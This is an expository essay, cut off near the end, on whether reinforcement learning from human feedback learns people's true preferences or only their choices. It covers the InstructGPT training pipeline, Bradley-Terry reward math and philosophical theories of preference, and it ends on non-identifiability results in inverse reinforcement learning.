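# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback learn what people want or what they do?

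## How human choices become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of an AI system's outputs to train it. People compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, a statistical model turns those picks into a score, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. Early versions trained simulated robots and game-playing programs. The method became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the system with RLHF. RLHF assumes that people's choices are noisy signs of preferences that stay the same from one question to the next. But people misjudge, contradict themselves and respond to wording, so it is an open question whether the system learns what people want or only what they do when asked to choose.

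Suppose a user asks which planet in the solar system is the hottest, and a language model produces two answers. The first is a confident claim that Mercury is the hottest because it is closest to the Sun. The second is that Venus is probably the hottest because its thick atmosphere traps heat, although Mercury is closer to the Sun. Venus is correct. An annotator, a person who compares or rates model outputs to produce training data, reads both answers and picks the first.

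The annotator may have made that choice because they believe Mercury is hotter, or because they have no idea and mistook confidence for knowledge. They may have been in a hurry. It is less likely, but possible, that they like short, firm answers and don't much mind whether the answers are true. The training data don't include the reason, only a preference label, which records that this annotator chose one output over the other.

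### The training pipeline

Most later work builds on the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers started with GPT-3, a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answered questions instead of continuing them.

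Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so a modest amount of reading yields many preference labels. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these labels. This was a second language model, altered to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number.

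In the last stage, the model being trained, known as the policy, wrote answers to a further 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the policy's probabilities moved away from those of the model it started from. They did this because a reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments, and a policy optimized too hard for its scores can produce answers that score well but that nobody would choose. No annotator labels the answers at this stage, so the only human judgment about Mercury and Venus that reaches the policy is what the reward model has already learned.

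### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is this formula for the probability that a person chooses output A over output B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, or values, of the two outputs, exp is the exponential function, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how consistently the person's choices follow value. If β is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either output, and as β grows, they pick the more valuable one more reliably.

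Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that people choose better options more often, and more reliably as the difference in value grows. AI researchers often call this assumption Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought human comparisons to modern deep learning, compares the model to Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two rewards predicts how often people pick one output over the other, in the same way that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

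If 75 out of 100 annotators choose Mercury, the odds are three to one. In the formula, the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the gap in reward, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, if β is 1, and about 0.55 if β is 2. The choices fit both values equally well because they determine only the product of β and the gap. InstructGPT's developers in effect set β to 1, which is harmless when all the choices are equally consistent. But when people are more consistent about some things than others, a single β makes more consistent choices look like stronger preferences. A trivial point that people judge carefully can then get a larger reward gap than an important point they judge carelessly.

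Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model predicts Mercury with 75% probability, the loss is 0.29 for each Mercury label and 1.39 for each Venus label, for an average of 0.56 over the 100 annotators. The average would be 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.65 for a prediction of 90%. It is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of annotators who chose Mercury, whether or not Mercury is the correct answer.

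Real reward models are rarely trained on many judgments of the same pair. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons had a single annotator, so the reward model had to generalise from one question to another. It predicted the choices of the annotators who supplied its training data 72% of the time, and those of other annotators 70% of the time. Annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a second annotator's choice would have. We can't tell from these figures how much of the remaining disagreement was error and how much was honest difference of taste.

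### From scores to behaviour

The last stage has an exact mathematical target, which Lambert (2026) derives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Training seeks the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting λ times its divergence from the starting model. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of what the policy writes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write β for this strength as well, though it has nothing to do with the β of human consistency.) The best possible policy is

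new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r / λ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The proof is short. With some algebra, the objective turns into a constant minus λ times the divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right-hand side. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the policy does best by matching that distribution. Actual training only approaches this optimum.

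If the reward gap is ln 3 and the starting model gives equal probability to the Mercury and Venus answers, the trained policy with λ = 1 favours Mercury three to one, as the annotators did. With λ = 0.5 the ratio is nine to one, and with λ = 0.1 it is three to the tenth power, or 59,049 to one. A weak penalty therefore turns a majority of three quarters into near-certainty instead of reproducing the spread of human choices. This makes the policy more reliable than the typical annotator when the majority is right, but worse than the annotators when the majority is wrong, since a quarter of them chose Venus.

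The starting model also affects the result. If it gave Venus ten times the probability of Mercury, Venus would still lead by ten to three at λ = 1, but Mercury would lead by almost 6,000 to one at λ = 0.1. So the penalty both guards against a faulty reward model and determines how far human judgments can override what the model learned in earlier training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative since 2023, uses the same formula in reverse to calculate an answer's reward from the ratio between the policy's probability of giving that answer and the starting model's. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the preference labels without a separate reward model, although Lambert points out that the policy still learns a reward implicitly.

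### Why researchers expected feedback to improve on imitation

Imitation is the simpler way to teach a machine, and a base model learns by imitating a vast amount of text, including its mistakes. If web pages often wrongly name Mercury as the hottest planet, a model that predicts web pages well will often do the same. Ouyang and colleagues argue that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making a model larger only improves it at the first.

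Imitating hand-picked experts removes some of the errors, but there are many tasks that people can judge and cannot demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. This limit concerned Christiano and colleagues. In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for most of the standard tasks in simulated robotics and Atari games, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

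For language, Lambert gives the same reason: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons also carry information that examples lack, since a rejected answer shows the model what to avoid. The chosen answer doesn't have to be good, only better than the rejected one.

In the first large test on language, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. This evidence is somewhat circular, because the annotators were grading a system built to please them. Annotators who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which slightly reduces this concern. Results that depend less on taste are more telling. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice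 as often as GPT-3 on a standard test of common misconceptions. When working from a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Still, judging is easier than producing only when the judge can tell a good result from a bad one. A person can recognize a backflip without being able to do one, but someone who has never read about Venus can't see that the Mercury answer is wrong and has to go by tone, length and plausibility. Ouyang and colleagues knew this and generally told annotators to skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked, but this helps only when annotators know they lack it.

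Annotators may not always prefer confident answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that their own instructions were the cause. They had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, so the annotators may have rewarded hedging itself, and the reward model may have learned to score it highly. Those annotators might well have chosen the hedged Venus answer, and might have done so even if it had been wrong.

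By 2026, human preference labels are one of several sources of the reward signal. According to Lambert, developers get a large share of their comparisons from other AI models, which cost less than a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a person. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result without using anyone's preferences, by matching the final answer or running tests. For tasks in between, a model can grade answers against a written list of criteria. Human labels are still used where no check exists and quality is partly a matter of taste, and leading companies regard their stock of these labels as a competitive advantage. The exact mix in the latest models is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while AI judgements have less noise but more bias. This is a practitioner's impression, and the claim about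 human data is the most disputed part.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Noise comes from random errors, such as clicking the wrong button or misreading a sentence, which tend to cancel out over many judgements. Bias comes from systematic errors, which push judgements in the same direction. For example, many people wrongly think that the planet closest to the Sun must be the hottest, and collecting more of their opinions does not correct the error.

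Suppose each of 101 annotators independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer. The majority will then be correct about 98% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more annotators will make it wrong even more often. A reward model trained on one label per pair combines evidence across similar questions instead of across annotators, but the same problem can arise. If people are drawn to the confident answer on a hundred different questions, the model can learn to reward confidence.

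The choice formula allows only for random error. Whenever β is above zero, the better option gets more than half of the choices, so if most people choose Mercury, the formula implies that Mercury is the better answer. Under this formula, a person almost never errs when the gap in value is very large. Real people sometimes do, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. No option can then get more than 95% of the choices, and a 75% rate implies a gap of 1.25 instead of 1.10. But the added error favors neither option, so if most people choose the worse answer, the formula still implies that it is the better one.

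*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the formula mainly for treating departures from ideal choice as random noise. Psychologists have documented many departures that are systematic. People respond to how a question frames the options, rely too heavily on the first number they hear, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. A model that treats all of these errors as noise will count some of them as preferences. Whether better assumptions could separate errors from preferences is a difficult mathematical question.

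### Whose preference, and which one

"Preference" can mean several things. Economists infer a person's revealed preferences from what that person chooses. A stated preference is what someone says they want when asked. A considered preference is what they would want with relevant information, time and clear reasoning.

Preference labels don't fit neatly into these categories. An annotator makes a choice, but gives up nothing by choosing, and is usually judging an answer to somebody else's question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such comparisons as stated preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method matched a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people. The formula, however, is used to infer value from a label exactly as an economist infers it from a purchase. And neither a stated nor a revealed preference for the answer "Mercury" is much evidence of a considered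 preference, since most people who asked for the hottest planet would switch to Venus as soon as they learned the facts.

Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different model, and asks which is better. A reader may not have a preference between them before being asked. They may form one on the spot from whatever the question makes salient, which is called a constructed preference. Whether any considered preference lies behind it is a philosophical question. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how RLHF inherited the opposite assumptions from economics and control theory: that preferences exist, can be measured as quantities, and stay fixed. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick prefer the name "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation without claiming to represent human values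 accurately.

Whether RLHF learns what people want is therefore at least three questions. The first is what the reward model fits. By design it fits the choices of particular annotators following particular instructions, but it takes experiments to find out which features of an answer it relies on to do so. The second is what the policy does after optimisation. That also depends on the starting model and the strength of the penalty, so policies trained with the same reward model can be more or less truthful than the annotators. The third is what the reward ought to be fitted to, which no measurement of either model can answer. This question came up in the InstructGPT project. The researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because, they wrote, "this is what we really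 care about".

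## Philosophical arguments about a rational preference behind irrational choices

Developers' choice of what to fit a reward to should depend partly on whether people who contradict themselves still have a consistent underlying preference. If such a preference exists, RLHF can succeed or fail at learning it. Otherwise, somebody has to choose the target because there is none to discover. Economists and philosophers were arguing about this long before language models existed, and participants in the current dispute mostly reuse their positions.

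### From choices to utility

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that made no assumptions about what goes on in a buyer's mind. Its one consistency condition was that a shopper who buys bundle A when B is also affordable never buys B when A is affordable. Later economists extended this condition to longer chains of purchases and proved that a shopper who meets it behaves as if following a single fixed ranking. On the strictest version of the revealed-preference view, "preference" means only this ranking, so there is no further question about what the shopper really wants.

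A ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), got a measure of strength from choices between gambles. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
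- Continuity: if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B in that person's eyes.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both come with the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four conditions ranks gambles by expected utility. We can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose a user likes a thorough answer best, a short answer less and a refusal least, and we give the thorough answer a utility of 1 and the refusal a utility of 0. If the user is indifferent between a short answer for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a thorough answer and a 30% chance of a refusal, the short answer has a utility of 0.7. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

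The theorem lets us describe a person's choices with numbers, but little more. It gives no reason to think that the numbers cause the choices or measure happiness, or that one person's 0.7 is comparable with another's. It also applies only to people who satisfy the axioms. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that RLHF relies on the theorem to justify a single numerical reward, and argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF. Annotators' preferences change during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the options are complex.

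Even if annotators satisfied all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, their comparisons would not reveal their von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Those utilities are derived from the risks a person would accept, and annotators are never offered a gamble. A reward model's scores reflect only how often people choose one answer over another. Training then maximises the average score, which trades a small chance of a terrible answer against many slight improvements, even though the scores don't reflect anyone's attitude to that trade.

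Sensible people can easily break the axioms. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, imagines someone comparing three flats. Flat C is small and close to nature, with a medium commute. Flat D is medium-sized and far from nature, with a short commute. Flat E is large and a medium distance from nature, with a long commute. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. Someone who prefers whichever flat is better on two of the three features will prefer D to C, E to D and C to E. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give flat E a higher number than itself.

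The axiom that matters most here is completeness, which requires a person comparing two options to prefer one or consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one with no political freedom. Someone might find neither better and yet not think them equally good. Defenders of the axiom reply that such a person could be exploited, because they could swap the first option for the second, then the second for a slightly worse version of the first, and end up with an avoidable loss. But the person can prevent this by never accepting anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational person's preferences can be incomplete, and I see no sign that the exploitation argument still holds given this reply.

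Amartya Sen objected to equating preference with choice. In an example from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest would like the last apple in a fruit basket but politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one. The guest therefore picks nothing over an apple when there is one apple, but an apple over nothing when there are two, which violates Samuelson's condition. The behaviour still makes sense, because the guest wants an apple but doesn't want to be the person who takes the last one.

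A defender of revealed preference can make the guest's choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options. But if an observer may split options whenever a choice looks odd, no behaviour can ever fail the test of consistency. To know which splits are legitimate, the observer must already know what matters to the guest, which is what the choices were supposed to reveal. The same problem arises with annotators. The InstructGPT contractors who rewarded hedging may have liked it, or may have been following the instruction to reward humility, and the preference label is identical in both cases.

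### What a better-informed person would want

One response is to keep preferences as the standard but correct them. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), argued that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid attention to the relevant information. A desire for a cigarette that lasts only while the smoker isn't thinking about lung disease fails this test.

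Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) refines this idea with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make things worse, while clear liquids would help. Railton argues that what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual, ignorant Lonnie to want. This can differ from what the informed Lonnie would want for himself, because informed people have different needs. For example, an expert on Venus doesn't need a simple explanation of its atmosphere, but would want a beginner to get one.

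These theories easily handle the annotator who picked Mercury because of a false belief. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, based a proposal for advanced AI on cases like this. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI help humanity in the same way, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and acting where those extrapolated wishes agree.

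RLHF involves no such extrapolation, so a developer who wants considered preferences has to improve the conditions for labelling, for instance by giving annotators sources to check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put Yudkowsky's principle, or the philosophical theories behind it, into practice. Even in principle, extrapolation may not give a single result, because people's eventual wishes may depend on the order in which they learn facts and which friends they talk to. Yudkowsky anticipated this and wanted the AI to hold back where the extrapolated wishes diverge. That is prudent, but it means accepting that some questions may have no extrapolated answer.

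A well-documented case shows both the appeal of the view and its limit. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility as a standard of rational choice, considered two pairs of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with a probability of 10%, $500,000 with 89% and nothing with 1%. In the other pair, Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with a probability of 11%, and Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with 10%. Like many people, Savage preferred 1 to 2 and 4 to 3. Savage then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

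| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

For tickets 12 to 100, the choice within each pair makes no difference. For tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should therefore prefer 3 to 4, and Savage changed his preference on the second pair. Allais understood the argument too but kept the original preferences. Two experts with the same facts reflected carefully and disagreed about whether those preferences were a mistake, so Savage's change may not have revealed a true preference that a mistake had hidden.

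### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists face a similar problem when they judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Many try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention and information, sound reasoning and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a peculiar picture of the mind, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain the shell's faults but take the inner agent's rationality for granted.

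The first example is an experiment with coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students, the choosers, said for a range of sums whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Others, the sellers, received a mug and said at which of the same sums they would sell it back. Both groups faced the same outcomes, since everybody left with either a mug or cash. The choosers' median valuation was $3.12, and the sellers' was $7.12. Presumably the sellers thought of losing a mug and the choosers of gaining one, and people give more weight to losses than to gains.

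If we treat these medians, for simplicity, as two answers from one person, we need a way to tell which is the true one. More information doesn't help, because nothing about the mug was hidden. Better reasoning may reveal that the answers conflict, but neither contains a false step that would show which to give up. We could equally say that selling makes people overvalue what they have or that choosing makes them undervalue what they would miss. An average of $5.12 would be consistent, but no fact about the person makes it correct.

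Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise just like an ordinary man, Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But unless there is a formula for weighing one against the other, this knowledge may not determine which he should choose. He has Joe's feelings, so he is still drawn to whatever is in front. Taking it breaks no principle of sound reasoning, so the framing effect can remain even without Joe's limitations.

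The argument's proponents don't apply it to every choice. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who is confused by the tariffs and pays more has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. The Mercury answer is a similar case, while the choice between Lambert's two goldfish poems is more like the cake example.

The best defence of purification drops the assumption of an inner agent. According to Thoma, its supporters can say that a purified preference is one the person ought to have, given their own desires and commitments, whether or not anything in their head already corresponds to it. Thoma then shows why this still doesn't yield a single answer. Even if people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, so that the mug owner should settle on some price, the demand for consistency and the owner's vague wishes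 may not determine which price. Until the owner settles on one, what the owner wants remains indeterminate. Thoma calls it the precision fallacy to infer that people have precise preferences we can measure from the claim that they should have precise preferences.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest keeping only the comparisons that come out the same way under every framing. For our composite person, the mug is better than $3 and worse than $8, and there is no answer for amounts in between. A standard reward model can't represent this lack of an answer. Suppose 90% of annotators choose response A over response B under one framing, 10% do under another, and the data contain equal numbers of both. If the framing isn't an input to the model, A gets half the choices and the fitted reward gap is zero, although each framing alone would give a gap of 2.2, in opposite directions.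 A gap of zero means that A and B are equally good, which is different from having no answer. Someone indifferent between a mug and $5 will take $5.10 over the mug, while someone with no settled price may waver at $5.10 just as much as at $5.

### Preferences made on the spot

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more awkward kind of inconsistency. Offered bets like a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $95, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away, using real payments and other controls, but reproduced it.

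A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no stored ranking and build one as they answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) extends the argument to AI. It points out that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and that preferences vary with whether a researcher asks for a choice, a rating or a price.

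This goes further than saying that people are biased. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high is biased because the reading differs from the person's true weight. If the bettor has no preference between the bets until someone asks, there is no earlier preference for the choice or the price to distort, or for a correction to recover.

This thesis would be too strong as a claim about all preferences, since people prefer health to illness however the question is worded. It is most plausible for choices between options that people value about equally. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets had similar average payoffs, so one would expect people to have no firm preference between them. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when their initial ones were weak or uncertain.

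RLHF involves many close calls because annotators often compare two competent answers to the same prompt. Lambert's lecture shows two answers, from different test versions of ChatGPT, that are hard to tell apart. The form of the question matters more in such cases. One public comparison site let people declare a tie, while an early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale with no middle, so annotators with no preference still had to favor one answer. Repeating the question can show how stable an annotator's answer is, but not whether the annotator had a preference before being asked.

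### Situations that change the standard

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised another difficulty from the audience at a talk by Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. *A philosopher's critique of RLHF*, a forum post, transcribes their exchange. Christian had described the experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Paul replied that it worked because the judges already knew what a backflip was. Paul argued that entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic or the arrival of the internet, are harder because people are bad at describing them in advance, and earlier judgements about what is better may no longer hold afterwards. Christian answered that models can express uncertainty. Paul replied that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is different from encountering something that is none of them.

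One commenter on the post objected that developers can use RLHF to train a model to ask questions when it is confused. The reply was that the model would first have to recognise that it should be confused, and training on familiar cases doesn't guarantee this. Developers can also collect new labels after the world has changed, and Paul noted that people learn quickly from a single example. New events are therefore a serious part of the problem, but the difficulty is how well judgements carry over to them and when to update those judgements.

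Another commenter connected the question with Paul's better-known work on transformative experience, which raises a problem that new labels don't solve. *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers choices such as whether to have a first child. The experience may change what a person cares about, and they can't know beforehand what it will be like. Someone who values solitude might remain childless and be glad of it, or have a child and become a person who is equally glad of that choice. Asking what the chooser would want with full information assumes that their values don't depend on which option they choose.

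Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take such a step, and the developers train it on how satisfied users are a year later. The assistant could do well by giving good advice, or by steering people towards lives that are easy to be satisfied with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish real changes in a person's values from learning. If a person only discovers what they liked all along, what they discover is a reasonable target. If their values really change, serving their present values may mean manipulating or freezing them, and combining past, present and future values requires weights that can't be derived from any of the three.

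### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore conclude that preferences should not be treated as basic. A preference records that one option ranks above another but not why. People form preferences by applying richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, that both describe and evaluate things. On their account, a person first evaluates the options under each relevant concept, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and finally decides. Two annotators may both choose the Venus answer, one because it is true and the other because it sounds modest. They will disagree about a true answer that sounds arrogant, and nobody can predict this from the preference label alone.

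Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF doesn't really collect preferences. Annotators judge whether an answer is a good one of its kind, using a standard such as following the instruction or being harmless, and a machine can learn that standard approximately from their labels. The researchers therefore propose to align each AI system with the standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what a person values, helps with a hard choice without pretending that one option is best, leaves room for the person's values to grow, and may refuse to harm others. The researchers accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks, such as solving homework problems, where people are willing to weigh correctness against length.

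Defenders of preferences can best reply by asking where the standards get their authority. Some people think a good assistant warns users about every risk, and others find such warnings insulting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the decision to agreement among those affected, but people agree to a standard because, on reflection, they prefer it to the alternatives. The standard then still rests on preferences, but these are about rules for answering instead of particular answers. Defenders can add that preferences protect people from those who claim to know better. If a user with full information still wants blunt answers, it is unclear why an ideal of good assistance should override that wish.

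This reply shows that a role can't replace people's considered views about how a system should behave, but it doesn't restore the simpler idea that each preference label measures something valuable in itself. A label often reflects a quick reaction to one pair of answers, while a person's verdict on a rule can draw on reasons, discussion and many cases. Still, the proposal changes less in practice than its wording suggests, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect developers to train assistants on human judgements of good assistance, and framing and error can still affect those judgements.

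### Three readings of one label

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that annotators may be doing any of three jobs, whereas the argument so far has assumed that they always do the same one. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about some fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority as representatives of the public by deciding how a system should behave. Which job annotators do affects whom developers should recruit and how they should handle disagreement.

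| Annotator's role | Whom to recruit | Disagreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | A sign that some are wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Part of the finding |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Something for a fair procedure to settle |

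Suppose a user asks for help with a seven-day water fast, and the model supplies a schedule with a brief warning. An annotator marks the answer as harmful, but the designers would have called it acceptable. If the annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgement, the label is an error and the designers may overrule it. InstructGPT's developers largely worked this way. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they looked for annotators who agreed with their own labels.

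If the label is evidence about whether the answer is harmful, the designers would be irrational to ignore it just because they disagree. How much weight they should give it depends on what the annotator knows, and a doctor's label should count for more than a designer's hunch. If the label is evidence about community opinion, it is like one response to a poll. If 40% of a good sample call the answer harmful, then 40% is the result, and recording only "acceptable" discards what the designers wanted to know.

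On the authority reading, the label gives the designers a reason to act even if it doesn't persuade them. A lone contractor doesn't have that authority. Coyne thinks a group can have it if its members are randomly chosen or representative and the designers have agreed to be bound by its decisions, much as a government can set up an independent agency and accept its rulings. The designers can't then dismiss members for disagreeing with them, because the group's authority depends on its independence.

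Now suppose the annotator's verdict depends on how the risk is described. The annotator calls the answer acceptable when told that 95% of people complete such a fast without complications, but harmful when told that 5% have complications. If the designers want to extend their own judgement, the right label is the one they would give themselves, and if their verdict also changes with the wording, they don't yet have a judgement to extend. If harmfulness is a matter of fact, at least one label is wrong, because the risk is the same under both descriptions. If the labels are a poll, both responses are informative, because they show that opinion is unsettled. A representative group with authority could settle the matter by deciding, even if it had no prior preference to discover. But whoever words the question would then share the group's power, so a fair procedure would at least have to show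 the group both descriptions.

Coyne thinks the role of a label should depend on its subject. A label about the correct dose of a medicine should serve as evidence of that dose, and one about offensiveness as evidence of community standards. A label about tone should mostly reflect the designers' judgement, while one about whether a model should take sides in political controversies should carry authority. Existing instructions rarely make the intended role clear. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and could reasonably have wondered whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suggests that this kind of uncertainty is one reason annotators so often disagree, and recommends collecting the different kinds of judgement separately. Developers would still need to decide how much each kind should count in the final reward, and they could base that decision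 on their own judgement, on evidence or on someone else's authority.

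## Mathematical results on recovering preferences from imperfect choices

Even if people have a settled preference behind their inconsistent choices, anyone learning from those choices has to work out which ones are mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied this problem as inverse reinforcement learning, inferring the reward someone is pursuing from what they do. RLHF is a simple case because annotators only choose between outputs.

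### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a planner. The reward says how good each action is in each situation. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains everything about how the person thinks, including false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. To set aside any shortage of data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

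This knowledge doesn't narrow down the reward at all. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway, so the pair fits the data perfectly. Three such fits are always available, and they give very different accounts of the annotator who picked the answer "Mercury":

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wanted the Mercury answer and chose well |
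| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wanted to avoid the Mercury answer and chose as badly as possible |
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wanted nothing and clicked out of habit |

The same ambiguity exists in the choice formula that RLHF uses. If three quarters of annotators choose Mercury, the labels fit a β of 1 with a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of Mercury, but they fit a β of −1 with a gap of 1.10 in favour of Venus equally well. Developers exclude the second reading by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the labels. Developers can't measure a bias from the labels either. If confident wording adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a choice, the data fit both a true gap of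 1.10 with no bias and a true gap of −2 with a bias of 3.10.

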